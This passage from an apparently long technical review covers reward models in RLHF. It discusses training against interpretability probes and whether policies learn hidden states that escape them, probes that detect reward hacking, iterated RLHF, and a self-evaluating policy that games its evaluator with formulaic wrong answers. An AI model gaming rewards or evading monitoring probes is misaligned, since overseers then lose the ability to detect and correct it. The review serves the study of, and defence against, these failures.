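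A frozen copy gives the reward some of the protection that Byrnes wants. But training can still change every part of the policy that the team later monitors, because a language model has no separate store of beliefs that training leaves unchanged.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, would accept training on probes only if developers keep an independent measure of alignment. They must not train on that measure or on anything remotely similar to it. The second requirement is harder to apply. Wehner and Fritz's held-out probes were trained on different examples, and their weights had an average cosine similarity of only 0.25 (1 would mean the same direction). But they read the same layer and were trained on the same classifier's labels, so they could share that classifier's mistakes.

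Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, defends the research in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. He points out that all training optimises some imperfect stand-in for good behaviour, and that nobody has shown that internals are always a worse choice than outputs. Internals may also capture things that outputs can't, such as whether a model behaved well only because it knew someone was watching. He expects training to take the easiest route, so a probe doesn't have to be impossible to fool if behaving well is easier than fooling it.

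Some readers replied that the held-out detector is what matters. One expected developers to adopt any method that seemed useful unless someone had already shown that it hid misbehaviour, when developers should first have to show that it doesn't. Nanda answered that breaking one kind of probe may leave others working, and that outsiders could easily test for the damage. He also doubts that interpretability is reliable enough yet to serve as the final test, and says he doesn't trust any existing lie detector. If he is right, developers risk less by training on these tools, but they also have less reason to trust them as a reward.

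Another reply challenged the idea that reinforcement learning is the safer method, arguing that a gradient through one probe may break only that probe, whereas a policy that learns by trial and error might find ways of thinking that escape many probes at once. Wehner and Fritz's fine-tuning results fit the first claim, since the probe used in training lost more accuracy than the held-out probes. Neither study tests the second claim. To test it, Prasad and colleagues would need held-out reward probes, preferably trained on human labels.

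Nanda worries about retraining the probe every hundred or so training steps. He thinks a team that keeps the probe frozen can probably train a working replacement at the end. If the team keeps replacing the probe, the policy faces pressure against every version, and he expects this to produce hidden states that no similar probe can read. One reader saw no reason why a model that had shifted its representations in a way a new probe could follow would later shift them in a way a new probe couldn't. Wehner and Fritz's results don't settle this, because they retrained their probes only once, after the model had stopped changing.

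An outside assessor who relies on probes would also need to know whether the developer had trained on similar ones. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, lists Goodfire as one of four groups that are to evaluate the company's models, safeguards and monitoring independently. Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, is fairly optimistic about monitoring, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, but thinks that developers must also control what models learn during training and should avoid some training techniques altogether.

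Goodfire has since built probes to detect reward hacking, which it describes in *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026). Proposed uses for the probes include stopping a run in which the model is cheating and finding broken or impossible training tasks so that developers can fix them. Goodfire is still researching how to prevent models from learning to cheat.

Fixing the tasks avoids much of the problem with using a probe as a reward. If a team only penalises or discards the attempts a probe flags, cheating that the probe misses still earns a reward. If the team instead repairs the fault that made the cheating possible, that kind of cheating no longer earns a reward, even in attempts the probe would have missed. One flagged attempt is enough for someone to find the fault, but the fault will remain if the probe misses every attempt that exploits it.

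## Retraining a reward model on outputs it has steered

The obvious fix for distribution shift is to label some of the steered policy's answers, retrain the reward model on them, and continue steering the policy with it. Whether this makes the score reliable again depends mostly on how much information the retraining adds that the policy and the reward model didn't already contain.

### Fresh labels on the policy's own answers

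Developers call this cycle iterated RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback). In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of it, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of people. In each round, the current policy generated pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the gold model marked the better answer. The researchers trained a new reward model on these labels, then trained the 410-million-parameter policy against it for 6,000 steps. Most of the reward models had only 70 million parameters, so they could imitate the gold model only roughly.

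Wolf and colleagues compared several ways of carrying information from one round to the next:

| Choice | Options | What worked best |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Latest round, all rounds, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds | All rounds |
| Reward model | Latest one, or several ways of combining it with earlier ones | Little difference for small reward models |
| Policy's starting point | Last round's policy, a blend, or the original policy | The original policy |

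In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from the original policy passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original kept a positive gold score at that divergence, whichever labels the reward model was trained on. The gap between the reward model's average score and the gold score narrowed with each round. But the gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four under every combination of choices.

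Part of the improvement came from having more labels, since a reward model trained on all four rounds has four times as many as the first. But runs that used only the latest 1,000 instructions also improved greatly, so the policy that wrote the labelled answers matters too.

A better reward model didn't always fix a policy that had already gone wrong. When training continued from the previous round's policy, the average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to long optimisation, which had left the policy's answers with too little variety.

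Retraining can also lag behind the policy. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) describes a loop in which the policy moves towards answers that the reward model overrates. Retraining may correct those scores, but by then the policy may have moved on to answers that nobody has labelled.

They simulated the loop with a policy that chooses a point in ten-dimensional space, where true quality has a single peak. When the reward model was a small network trained on the 50 most recent points, the policy ended up far from the peak. Training on the 500 most recent points didn't reliably help, but training on every point did, which fits Wolf and colleagues' finding about old labels. Using a larger network also mostly solved the problem.

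Gauthier and colleagues suggest using the change in a score as a warning. If $r_{t-1}$ and $r_t$ are the scores before and after the latest update, a simple version of their method steers with

$$r_t(x,y)+\gamma\,\bigl[r_t(x,y)-r_{t-1}(x,y)\bigr].$$

If retraining lowers an answer's score from 6 to 5, the old score was probably too high and the new one may still be. With $\gamma=1$, the correction subtracts the one-point drop again, so the policy receives a reward of 4. In a test with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, an outside judge compared answers from policies trained with and without a version of this correction. The corrected policy won on 242 questions, lost on 201 and tied on 374, a small advantage from a single training run. When the correction used the simulated true preferences instead of the change in scores, the policy won on 440 and lost on 256. Much of the possible benefit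 therefore depended on outside information.

### When the policy has only one style

New labels can correct only those errors that affect the comparisons people make. Suppose a reward model scores an answer by its content $c$, plus a bonus $b$ if the answer uses bullet points. It has learned $b=2$, but people prefer plain text and the right value is $-1$. Steering then makes the policy use bullet points every time. When people compare two of its answers, the difference between their scores is

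$$(c_1+b)-(c_2+b)=c_1-c_2.$$

The bonus cancels out, so no number of such labels can correct it. Retraining may still improve the reward model's judgement of content, and the model would score well on a test that used the policy's current answers. But when two answers have equally good content and only one has bullet points, the model predicts that people will choose the one with bullet points 88% of the time, while they actually choose it 27% of the time. The mistake persists, as it did with the earlier policy whose answers were all the same length.

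A few plain answers would be enough to correct it. If 1% of the policy's answers were plain, about 20 of 1,000 random pairs would contain one answer in each style. Assuming the content scores are accurate, those 20 pairs would estimate $b$ with a standard error of about 0.5. But if only 1 in 10,000 answers were plain, the 1,000 pairs would have an 18% chance of including any. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) makes the general point that sampling from the policy may never produce the best answer if the policy gives it a low probability.

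One reason to keep old labels is that the original policy may have written in both styles. Another safeguard is to compare each new answer with one from a fixed reference model, as Gauthier and colleagues did in their language-model experiment.

Reweighting the old labels towards the current policy could remove this protection. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retrain the reward model without any new labels by giving each old pair the weight

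$$w=\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_1)\,\pi_{\text{new}}(y_2)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_1)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y_2)}.$$

If the new policy is ten times as likely as the old one to write each answer in a pair, that pair gets a weight of 100. Training therefore focuses the reward model on the kinds of answers the policy now writes. Policies trained this way did better than standard ones on summaries and chatbot answers. But if a policy always uses bullet points, a pair with a plain answer would get a weight near zero, so the method would discard the comparisons that could correct $b$.

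The weights can also leave very little usable data. If 10 of 1,000 old pairs have a weight of 100 and the rest have a weight of 0.01, the estimate is about as precise as one from 10 pairs. Ackermann and colleagues' method can flatten the weights to reduce this problem, but this adds some bias.

### Collecting labels where the reward model is uncertain

A team can also choose which comparisons to label. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) did this at Google DeepMind with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy. They gave the reward model 100 extra scoring heads, small networks that start from different random weights and read the same hidden states. The policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt, which can form 120 pairs. For each pair, every head predicted the chance that a person would prefer one answer to the other, and the system requested a label for the pair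 on which the predictions varied most.

The heads can vary widely or not at all when their average prediction is 50%. If every head predicts 50%, people may be divided, and another label would add little. If half the heads predict 10% and the other half 90%, a label would show which half is closer to the truth. For one prompt, which asked whether a comment was positive or negative, the least informative pair of answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

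With fewer than 20,000 labels, the method matched ordinary training on 200,000 labels from the original policy. The labels came from a larger reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the experiment doesn't show how much human labelling the method would save. Part of the tenfold saving came from updating the policy and the reward model after every batch of 64 labels, which helped considerably even with randomly chosen pairs. Asghari and colleagues project a thousandfold saving at a million labels, an extrapolation far beyond their data.

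The method doesn't solve the bullet-point problem, because it chooses only among answers that the policy has just written. If all 16 use bullet points, the heads may disagree strongly about $b$, but that disagreement cancels in every pair. The team would have to add an answer without bullet points from another source. As in other ensembles, the heads can also agree on a wrong score.

### Reading the policy's hidden states

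Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, tried to keep a reward model up to date without any new labels. Their method, R2M, gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states as well as its text. An ordinary reward model condenses the text into a vector $H$ and turns that into a score. R2M adds a small attention layer that uses $H$ to extract a second vector, $\hat H$, from the policy's last-layer hidden states. The score then depends on

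$$H_{\text{final}}=(1-\omega)\hat H+\omega H,$$

where $\omega$ starts near 1 and falls during training, so the policy's hidden states gradually gain influence.

After each policy update, R2M takes the answers with the highest and lowest scores for each prompt and treats them as a labelled pair. It trains only the attention layer and the scoring head, with an extra loss term that spreads out the scores for each prompt. The table gives results for a Llama policy of 8 billion parameters on AlpacaEval 2, where an outside language model compares answers and the win rate allows for their length:

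| Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Frozen, reads text only | 28.4% |
| Scoring head retrained on its own labels, reads text only | 31.0% |
| R2M | 34.5% |
| R2M with random noise in place of hidden states | 25.4% |
| R2M without retraining | 24.4% |

The reward model's accuracy on a separate set of labelled pairs rose from 72.3% to 78.6%. The outside judge and the test labels don't depend on R2M's own scores, so the improvement isn't just agreement with those scores.

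It is somewhat surprising that R2M helps, because the pairs it creates repeat what the reward model already predicts. If the reward model scores a flattering answer 6 and an honest one 4, R2M labels the flattering answer the winner, and the update pushes the scores further apart. The new information probably comes from the policy's network, which may represent aspects of the text that the reward model's network misses. If so, a frozen copy of the original policy might help as much as the current policy. Testing this would show whether the reward model needs information from the current policy or whether a second network is enough.

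Huang and colleagues also prove that R2M has a lower upper bound on its error than an ordinary reward model. That doesn't guarantee a smaller error, and both bounds contain the same term for distribution shift, so the proof doesn't show that hidden states reduce the part of the error that steering causes.

R2M is a less independent evaluator than an ordinary reward model because its score for a text depends on the policy that supplied the hidden states. Two policies could write the same answer and get different scores. *Features as Rewards* used a frozen copy to keep the reward from depending on the policy's hidden states, a protection R2M lacks. R2M is also retrained throughout, which raises Nanda's concern about repeatedly retrained probes. A team that steers with R2M would do better to evaluate the finished text with a separate model.

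### A few true answers

The evaluator is even closer to the policy in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026). They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and used the same model with its current weights as the evaluator. After each solution, they asked it "Is the answer correct?" and used the log probability of "yes" as the reward. The evaluator therefore changed with every policy update, without any labels.

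At first, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did when the reward came from the true answers. But after much longer training, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. Solutions became formulaic, and they repeated the final answer or insisted that it was the only logical conclusion. In one problem, a customer needed to spend $18 for free delivery and had ordered food worth $15. The policy's solution began with the answer that the customer should order another $12 of food, then gave the existing order as $18 and included the equation $18-18+12=12$.

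Averaging the policy's evaluation with those of three other frozen models made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse. The policy found patterns that most of the evaluators accepted.

Including the true answer in the evaluator's prompt for some of the problems did help. Accuracy stayed stable throughout the long run when 10% of the prompts included true answers, and it declined only slightly when 1% did.

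Rentschler and Roberts suggest that a few known answers anchor the evaluator's notion of correctness. The logarithm may also help. Suppose a correct solution gets a probability of 0.95, while a trick with a wrong answer gets 0.99. The trick then earns $\ln(0.99/0.95)\approx0.041$ more. When the evaluator's prompt includes the true answer, suppose the trick gets 0.01 and a correct solution gets 0.99, so the trick earns about 4.6 less. If a share $f$ of prompts includes the true answer, the trick's average advantage is

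$$0.041\,(1-f)-4.6f.$$

The policy's net gain from the trick is 0.041 when the evaluator is given no true answers, about −0.005 when it is given them for 1% of problems, and about −0.42 at 10%. In this example, 1% is just enough to stop the trick from benefiting the policy. The policy can't limit the trick to unchecked problems, because the true answer appears only in the evaluator's prompt.

If this explanation is right, the result depends on details of the training. The algorithm that Rentschler and Roberts adapted normally rescales rewards so that each prompt has a similar influence, but they left that step out. With rescaling, a large penalty on 1% of prompts might not outweigh a small gain on the other 99%. The policy also has to be able to solve the problems, because otherwise an honest attempt would fail the check too. Repeating the test with a frozen evaluator would help separate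 the two explanations, since how it judges correctness couldn't change during training.

### Why evaluation data must stay out of retraining

Once a reward model has been trained on a set of labels, its agreement with those labels is no longer good evidence that its scores are right. Suppose the reward model's score and a person's rating of an answer each have an independent error with variance 1, so the gap between them has variance 2. If retraining makes the scores match the ratings exactly, the gap disappears, but the scores still have an error variance of 1 because they now contain the raters' errors. A second group of raters, with independent errors of the same variance, would again find a gap with variance 2.

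If the team then evaluates the steered policy with the same ratings, or with a reward model trained on them, the raters' mistakes can count as improvements. Gemini's mistakes could count as improvements in the same way in Prasad and colleagues' study.

The usual safeguard is to test on prompts held back from training. Asghari and colleagues used 200,000 prompts for training, 1,000 for choosing settings and another 1,000 for the final comparison. Wolf and colleagues tested on 2,000 instructions they hadn't used in training. But in both experiments the model that supplied the training labels also judged the results, so testing on new prompts couldn't reveal that model's mistakes. To find them, a team needs different raters or an answer key. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends held-out human judgements together with adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks.

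Each round, the team needs to label the current policy's answers to the held-out prompts and add them to the held-out set, because the policy no longer writes answers like the old labelled ones. Some comparisons should include answers in other styles, or the evaluation will miss the same errors as the retraining. If the team later adds the failures it finds to the training data, it needs new prompts for the next evaluation.

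Holding back some labels for evaluation would probably weaken training only slightly. By the trend Aouad and colleagues found, training on 9,000 comparisons instead of 10,000 would lower the peak gold score by about 0.6%. The remaining 1,000 could measure a win rate near 50% with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points.
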